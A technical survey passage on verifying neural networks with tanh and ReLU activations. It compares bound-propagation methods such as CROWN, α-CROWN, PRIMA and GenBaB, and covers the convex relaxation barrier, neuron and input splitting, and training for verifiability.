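Training networks of different depths to compute nearly the same function improves the comparison. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) uses regression tasks on which depth barely affects accuracy. On a pendulum model, its ordinary baseline network explained 99.4% of the variance with three layers and 99.3% with eight.

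The paper's own networks compute the difference of two subnetworks, each of which can only increase when an input increases. Evaluating both subnetworks at two opposite corners of the input box bounds the output without relaxing any activation function. On deep networks, the resulting range was tighter than CROWN's and only 5.1% larger than α-CROWN's. This is only indirect evidence that the gaps between CROWN's fixed lines add up with depth, because the training explicitly shrank the two-corner range, which gives that method an advantage.

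Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in how loosely a given method bounds them. Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], whose true range is [0, 1]. It can be written in two ways as a difference of increasing functions:

x − 2·max(x − 1, 0)  or  min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0)

The two-corner method gives [−2, 2] for the first and [−1, 1] for the second. So comparing networks on the same task does not fully isolate the effect of depth, because their weights also affect the bounds.

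Recurrent networks come closer, since they apply the same weights at every time step. With tanh, the pre-activations at step t are

yₜ = W·tanh(yₜ₋₁) + V·xₜ + b

where W holds the recurrent weights, V the input weights and xₜ the input at that step. A verifier unrolls the loop and treats each step as a layer, so a longer sequence acts as a deeper network with unchanged weights. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, study tanh and ReLU networks of this kind on CIFAR-10 images reshaped as sequences and on the pen strokes of MNIST digits. They attribute many failed proofs on robust inputs to relaxation errors that accumulate over the steps, and they refine the selected neurons in time order because an early improvement tightens everything after it. Their experiments vary the sequence length, but mainly to measure what the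 refinement gains.

Sequence length is not a pure measure of depth either. Lin and Hong allow a perturbation of up to ε at every time step, so each extra step adds uncertainty about the input and can widen the true output range as well as loosen the bounds.

How much an extra step loosens the bounds must also depend on the recurrent weights, since in the earlier recurrence for the error band, old errors shrink when the weights are small and grow when they are large.

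With a cruder method, extra steps may not loosen the bounds at all. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) passes only an interval for each hidden value from one step to the next. Each interval starts as [−1, 1], the output range of tanh. If the inputs have the same range at every step, the intervals never widen. For a single neuron with recurrent weight 0.5 and no input, the half-width falls from 1 to 0.462 and then to 0.227. With weight 2, it falls only slightly and settles at about 0.958.

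### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues tested whether more computation could remove the looseness in bounds for ReLU networks, as it would if the only cause were a poor choice of lines. They considered every method that encloses each activation function in a convex region over its pre-activation interval and then bounds the output over all the values that these regions allow. Back-substitution with a pair of lines is one such method. The best possible method of this kind uses the smallest convex region around each curve and solves the resulting optimization problem exactly. No other method of this kind can give a tighter bound, and Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

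Salman and colleagues prove that the same barrier limits methods that optimize over dual variables, even though these methods can start from the original curves instead of the convex regions. Dual variables move the equations linking the layers into the objective, so each neuron contributes a linear function to be minimized over its own curve. A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the smallest convex region containing it, so keeping the exact curve doesn't tighten the bound. The theorem covers tanh and sigmoid as well as ReLU.

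To find out how tight the bounds could get, they solved a linear program for each end of every hidden neuron's interval, then one for each rival class. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The bounds improved, but most of the gap to the exact solver's limits remained. For the normally trained network in the table above, the upper limit on the robust error fell from 35.1% to 26.4%, compared with the exact solver's limit of 13.5%. For the adversarially trained network, it fell from 71.3% to 61.6%, compared with 34.4%.

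Even with these bounds, the PGD radius was still 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained with the verifier's own bounds, and between 1.5 and 2 for all the CIFAR-10 networks. Each ratio is a median over only ten images, and the PGD attack may account for part of each gap.

For tanh, the theory shows that a ceiling exists, but not how far it lies below the true value. All the experiments used ReLU, where the smallest convex region around the graph is a triangle that a linear program can represent exactly. The region around a tanh curve has partly curved edges, so the same experiment would need a more general convex solver. The experiments also did not isolate the effect of depth, but they show that a substantial gap can remain in a ReLU network with only two hidden layers, even with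 the best intervals any method of this kind can compute.

The ceiling applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately over an interval. Branching avoids it by splitting the intervals, and other methods avoid it by tracking which pre-activations can occur together. SDP-CROWN, an earlier ReLU verifier, intersects the box of pre-activations with an ellipsoid to remove corners of the box. Chiu and colleagues drop the box and work directly with the set that the weighted sums produce from the previous layer's set.

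## What can be done to tighten the early bounds?

For both tanh and ReLU, the remedy that needs the least computation is to bound the hidden layers by back-substitution instead of interval arithmetic. Back-substitution accounts for shared inputs, which interval arithmetic ignores. In the earlier example, where z = 2·tanh(x) − 2·tanh(x/2) and x ranges over [−1, 1], back-substitution narrowed the interval for z from [−2.447, 2.447] to [−0.817, 0.817].

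In *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) measured how much several such remedies help on ReLU networks. They used 85 problems from a competition benchmark of MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer. They computed the pre-activation intervals by one of five methods, then passed them to a mixed-integer solver, allowing 20 minutes in total for each problem. A ReLU neuron counts as fixed if its interval does not straddle zero, because the neuron is then exactly linear.

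| Method for the intervals | Average width | Fixed neurons, of about 756 | Problems solved, of 85 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,028 | 122 | 37 | 712 s |
| CROWN | 96 | 454 | 62 | 349 s |
| α-CROWN | 54 | 487 | 61 | 346 s |
| Mixed-integer program over all preceding layers | 12.9 | 654 | 79 | 202 s |
| Mixed-integer program over a few preceding layers | 12.4 | 654 | 80 | 155 s |

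Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN makes the average interval about 20 times narrower. The improvement is probably smaller on tanh networks, because saturation limits how wide the intervals from interval arithmetic can become.

### Tuning the lines for each hidden neuron

The next step is to tune the slopes of the bounding lines for the hidden neurons' intervals as well as for the final margin. The lower and upper bounds of each interval can each have their own lines in the earlier layers, chosen to make that bound as tight as possible. This removes the error from poorly chosen lines, and it also works for tanh.

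In the example, the limiting tangents give an upper bound of 0.817 on z. If the verifier instead uses the tangent to tanh(x) at x = 0.922, which has slope 0.471, and keeps the limiting tangent below tanh(x/2), the x terms cancel. The upper bound on z is then the constant 0.603, close to the true maximum of 0.599. On the narrower interval [−0.603, 0.603], the gap between the limiting tangents around tanh(z) falls from 0.068 to 0.031.

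The number of slopes grows quickly. In a network with six layers of 500 neurons, each bound on a sixth-layer neuron uses one line for each of the 2,500 earlier neurons. Each of the 500 neurons in that layer has two bounds, so the layer needs 2.5 million slopes. A graphics processor can tune many of them at once, and in Zhao and colleagues' test α-CROWN took only 1.4 seconds longer than CROWN to compute the intervals. It narrowed them by almost half but solved one fewer problem than CROWN.

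### Solving a separate problem for each neuron

A verifier can also use a general-purpose solver to find the smallest and largest pre-activation that the preceding layers allow for each neuron. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, notes that the number of these optimization problems grows in proportion to the number of neurons, which can reach the millions. Much of the research has therefore focused on approximate intervals that take less computation.

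Zhao and colleagues limit the cost by including only a few layers in each problem. To bound a neuron in layer t, they choose an earlier layer s and solve two problems:

minimize and maximize zₜ, subject to the exact equations of layers s + 1 to t and the known ranges of layer s's outputs

Rolling-horizon tightening then moves the window forward by one layer and uses the new intervals in the next problems. Inside the window, the solver accounts for shared inputs and the exact shape of each ReLU. At the start of the window, it treats the outputs of layer s as independent, so it loses any correlations between them.

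The window must therefore be long enough. On one difficult problem, a window of two layers fixed no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three fixed almost as many as the full network did. The intervals from short windows were slightly narrower on average than those from the full-depth problems, probably because each problem had a 30-second limit and the larger ones were more likely to reach it. The experiments used 512 processor threads, so the times in the table are not those of an ordinary computer.

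This remedy is much less effective for tanh. Zhao and colleagues assume ReLU throughout and leave other activation functions to future work. Their solver gets tighter bounds than the convex relaxation barrier allows because integer variables can represent ReLU exactly, unlike tanh. Covering each tanh curve with thin strips would take several integer variables per neuron, and a linear program with straight bounds would still be limited by the barrier. Zhao and colleagues also stop work on a ReLU neuron as soon as they know its sign, a shortcut that wouldn't work for tanh.

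### Constraints on several neurons at once

Another way past the single-neuron barrier is to bound several activations jointly. In the toy network, z₁ and z₂ always lie in the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1, where

tanh(z₂) − tanh(z₁) ≤ 0.925

On the surrounding box, the difference can reach 1.523. The margin is 1 minus this difference, so the joint constraint proves the property on its own. Separate bounds on each tanh that hold over the whole box cannot express that constraint.

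*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) computes such constraints automatically for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and other functions.

1. Divide each layer into sets of ten neurons and form overlapping groups of three within each set.
2. For each group, bound every pre-activation and the sums and differences of the pre-activations. For a pair of neurons this gives eight inequalities, which describe the toy network's diamond exactly. For three neurons it gives 26.
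3. Cut each neuron's interval in two, which makes eight regions for a group of three, and enclose tanh on each region with DeepPoly's lines.
4. Compute a convex region that contains all eight pieces. Its faces are linear constraints that link the three inputs to the three outputs.
5. Add the constraints from all groups to a linear program for the whole network and solve it.

Step 3 splits the intervals, but step 4 merges the pieces, so the verifier still solves only one problem. Computing the exact convex hull of the pieces can take minutes for a single group of tanh neurons. Müller and colleagues approximate the hull from outside in about 10 milliseconds.

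On the four MNIST tanh networks that Shi and colleagues later reused, PRIMA verified 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly did, but the time per image rose from about half a second to between 28 and 183 seconds. The gain on the three fully connected networks cannot be attributed to PRIMA's joint constraints alone, because Müller and colleagues also tightened each neuron's interval with a linear program. They did not do this on the convolutional network, where the number of verified images rose from 16 with DeepPoly to 30 with PRIMA.

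Better lines for single neurons helped more than joint constraints. Shi and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, with tuned slopes but without branching, verified more images than PRIMA on all eight of these sigmoid and tanh networks. On the convolutional tanh network, it verified 69 images, PRIMA verified 30, and even plain CROWN verified 55. PRIMA starts from DeepPoly's lines, which are loose on that network, and its joint constraints evidently did not make up for that looseness. A verifier could combine joint constraints with tuned lines, but this comparison does not test that.

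Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce the computation by forming joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. They score neurons by how much the output's range depends on them and take the highest-scoring ones from a single layer. Each constraint limits the total obtained by adding or subtracting the errors of these neurons' lines. Two neurons give four combinations of signs and three give 20, and the verifier forms each combination once with the upper lines' slopes and once with the lower lines' slopes. A gradient search then tightens the limits, and linear programs use the resulting constraints to narrow the intervals.

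Shmuel and Katz added a step to Marabou, a verifier that otherwise uses DeepPoly's bounds, to compute joint constraints for selected neurons. The step ran once, before Marabou began splitting cases. Marabou then solved 301 of 344 problems, compared with 202 without the step. A version that computed joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94 because it usually ran out of time. On a network that combines leaky ReLU with sigmoid, the selective version solved 27 of 36 problems, while ordinary Marabou and the version for nearly all neurons each solved 18. Shmuel and Katz did not test tanh. They also compared their method only with others inside Marabou, so we can't tell whether it would improve on tuned linear bounds.

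### A barrier for joint constraints too

Joint constraints tighten the bounds, but they cannot make them exact for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove this even for a verifier that computes the tightest possible convex region for each whole layer. The proof rests on a small ReLU network with two inputs in [−1, 1]. Its first hidden layer computes

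u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)  and  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give the points (2, 0) and (0, 2). A convex region that contains both must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. But no input produces (1, 1), and the true minimum of the output is 1. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude the point, because those layers can process it perfectly well. Multiplying the output by a large number makes the error as large as one likes.

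Considering several layers together does not remove the barrier unless the relaxation covers every layer in the network. If it covers any fixed fraction below 100%, adding enough layers that merely copy their inputs can separate the two halves of the network. Mao and colleagues extend the result to tanh by approximating the ReLU construction with tanh networks as closely as needed. The theorem proves that networks with this barrier exist, but it does not establish how loose the bounds are on a typical trained network.

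Splitting the problem into parts restores completeness for ReLU networks, and joint constraints can reduce the number of parts. Mao and colleagues show that for a ReLU network that computes the largest of d numbers, branch and bound needs 2^(d−1) parts with single-neuron bounds but only one with joint constraints. They conclude that convex relaxations should be used as a step within a method such as branch and bound.

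### Splitting tanh neurons

GenBaB, a method by Shi and colleagues, applies branch and bound to tanh and many other nonlinear functions. It first tries to prove the property with tuned linear bounds. If that fails, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately.

1. Take an unproved subproblem, and choose a neuron with interval [l, u] and a split point p between l and u.
2. Create two subproblems, one with the interval [l, p] and the other with [p, u], and construct new lines around tanh on each.
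3. Compute a new lower bound on the margin for each subproblem.
4. Discard the subproblems whose bound is positive and return the others to the pool.

The property is proved when the pool is empty. In the experiments, the verifier gave up after 300 seconds.

In step 3, the verifier also needs to use the constraint that the pre-activation z is on one side of p. On the part where z ≤ p, the term β(z − p) is zero or negative for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on the sum of the margin and this term is also a lower bound on the margin. Back-substitution can include the term by adding β to the coefficient of z, and a gradient search tunes β together with the slopes. This multiplier is the β in α,β-CROWN.

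#### Where to split

Zero, the natural split point for ReLU, has no special advantage for tanh. GenBaB scores a split point by the total area between the lines on the two parts:

∫ from l to p of (upper line − lower line) dz + ∫ from p to u of (upper line − lower line) dz

and chooses the p with the smallest total. For the interval [−1, 2], the lines with the least area on each part give these results:

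| Split point | Area on the left part | Area on the right part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | – | – | 1.111 |
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.559 | 0.640 |
| 0.5 (the midpoint) | 0.143 | 0.203 | 0.346 |
| 0.87 | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.248 |

Splitting at zero leaves more than two and a half times as much area as the best split, which is at 0.87. Splitting at zero makes the left part almost exact, but the right part still contains the whole bend from steep to flat. The split at 0.87 separates the steep stretch of the curve from the flat one. The best point depends on how the verifier constructs its lines. A small total area does not guarantee the best bound on the margin, for the same reason that the least-area lines do not.

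GenBaB computes the best split points before verification to save time at every split. It goes through a fine grid of possible intervals and stores the best split point for each in a table. During verification, it looks up the nearest interval and uses the midpoint if the table gives no valid point. Building the table took 55 seconds for a tanh model, and the same table can be reused for any number of images.

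#### Which neuron to split

Recomputing the margin's bound for every possible split would be too slow, so GenBaB estimates it. For each candidate, it replaces the neuron's lines with those for one part of the split and updates the linear bound on the margin at that layer. It then inserts the linear formula in the input that it saved when it first bounded the neuron's pre-activation, instead of substituting back through all the earlier layers. This single step approximates the new bound. BaBSR, an older method for ReLU networks, stops before this step and ignores the term that contains the pre-activation.

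This estimate matters more for tanh than the table of split points does. On CIFAR-10 networks with 100 neurons per layer, a version with BaBSR's estimate and midpoint splits verified 34 images on the four-layer network and 8 on the six-layer network. The new estimate raised these counts to 48 and 10, and the table added one more image on the four-layer network. The table helped more on networks with GELU, where it raised one count from 74 to 82.

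#### Intervals that stay fixed

After a split, GenBaB updates only the interval of the neuron it split. It keeps all other intervals from the initial attempt, because recomputing them for thousands of subproblems would be slow. A split in an early layer therefore does not narrow the intervals of later layers.

In the example, suppose the verifier splits the first-layer neuron with pre-activation x at zero and considers the part where x ≥ 0. Recomputing the interval for z with tuned lines would give about [−0.02, 0.60]. GenBaB would keep the original [−0.603, 0.603], which is about twice as wide, so the lines around tanh(z) would be no tighter than before. The final bound would still improve because the lines around tanh(x) are tighter, but the looseness from the wider interval for z would remain.

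#### How much splitting helps

The table shows how many of 100 images α,β-CROWN verified on each tanh network. The CIFAR-10 images are again the preselected hard cases.

| Tanh network | Without splitting | With GenBaB | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 200 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 69 | 75 | 98 |
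| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 100 | 25 | 49 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 100 | 6 | 10 | 100 |

Splitting almost doubled the number of proofs on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, but it added only four on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network and none on the six-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the remaining MNIST images are too loose for splitting to produce a proof, possibly because the network was not trained to be robust.

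This explanation fits how GenBaB works, since splitting cannot narrow the later intervals that made the initial bounds loose. But the paper includes no test of whether recomputing those intervals would have helped. Depth alone also cannot explain the small gains, because splitting raised the count from 43 to 64 on a CIFAR-10 sigmoid network with the same six layers of 100 neurons.

Splitting also helped a little on LSTMs, which combine tanh and sigmoid with products. The count rose from 82 to 84 on an MNIST model, and from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14 on two CIFAR-10 models.

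GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2023, 2024 and 2026. These wins are weak evidence about tanh, because the organizers' overview of the 2026 benchmarks includes sigmoid but not tanh. A 2023 benchmark tests branching on a mixture of functions. The verifier checks whether a network's plan for running power plants satisfies physical constraints, and the formulas contain ReLU, sigmoid, sine and products. PGD found a counterexample to one of the 23 properties, and GenBaB proved the other 22. The verifier proved 16 without splitting and 21 when it split only ReLU neurons, so most of the improvement on this benchmark did not depend on splitting the smooth functions.

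### Splitting the input region

A verifier can split the input box instead of a neuron's interval, then compute bounds separately on each smaller box. If it recomputes the intervals for each box, they become narrower in every layer. In the example, restricting x to [0, 1] also narrows the interval of the second first-layer neuron, x/2, and tuned lines then give [0, 0.602] for z, compared with a true range of [0, 0.599]. The method works for any activation function, since each smaller box is an ordinary verification problem.

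Halving the range of each input to a controller with four inputs gives 16 boxes and halves the width of every first-layer interval. Doing the same to an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Splitting only one pixel gives two boxes, but if a first-layer neuron has weights of equal size for all the pixels, its interval narrows by only about 0.06%. Splitting the neuron's interval at its midpoint halves the width directly, which is why verifiers for image networks usually split neurons.

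For control systems, Akinwande and colleagues compared splitting only the initial states with a method that can also split states at later time steps. With 96 subproblems each, the second method's final set of reachable states was smaller by a factor of 1.4 on one benchmark and 1.7 on another, but it took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. After splitting a later state, their verifier recomputes the ranges of all subsequent states for each part. This recomputation is practical partly because the systems have only a few state variables, whereas an image network has hundreds or thousands of neurons.

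### Training the network to have narrow intervals

The remedies so far leave the network unchanged, but one can also train a network so that even quickly computed bounds are tight. Ordinary training rewards a large margin on each training image, while training for verifiability rewards a large provable lower bound on that margin over the whole input box. Roth notes that this works in principle whenever the bound is differentiable with respect to the weights. Gradient descent then penalizes weights that make the intervals wide, and smaller weights also slow the growth of the error from layer to layer.

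The gains can be large. Müller and colleagues tested a convolutional ReLU network for MNIST trained with DiffAI, a method of this kind. At ε = 0.3, their verifier proved 775 of the first 1,000 test images robust, out of at most 804 that could be. On a normally trained network with five layers of 100 neurons, it proved 510 out of at most 842, even at the much smaller ε of 0.026.

But training with provable bounds lowers accuracy. The DiffAI network classified 92.9% of the images correctly, while the normally trained ReLU networks in the same comparison reached 94.7% to 97.2%. Those ReLU networks were fully connected, so the comparison probably understates the loss of accuracy for a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, a residual network trained with provable bounds for ε = 8/255 classified only 29% of the images correctly. Müller and colleagues verified 249 of its 290 correct classifications.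 Two convolutional networks trained on PGD examples, and tested at ε = 2/255, classified 63% of the images correctly.

These figures are from 2021 and cover ReLU networks, so they do not establish how much accuracy a tanh network would lose. More recent work still treats training as an open problem. Mao and colleagues point out that existing methods train with single-neuron bounds, which cannot be exact even for a network that computes the larger of two numbers. They suggest training with joint constraints instead, but leave the algorithms to future work. Fingerhut and colleagues' 2026 method changes the architecture as well as the training, so it cannot tighten the bounds of an ordinary, already-trained tanh network.
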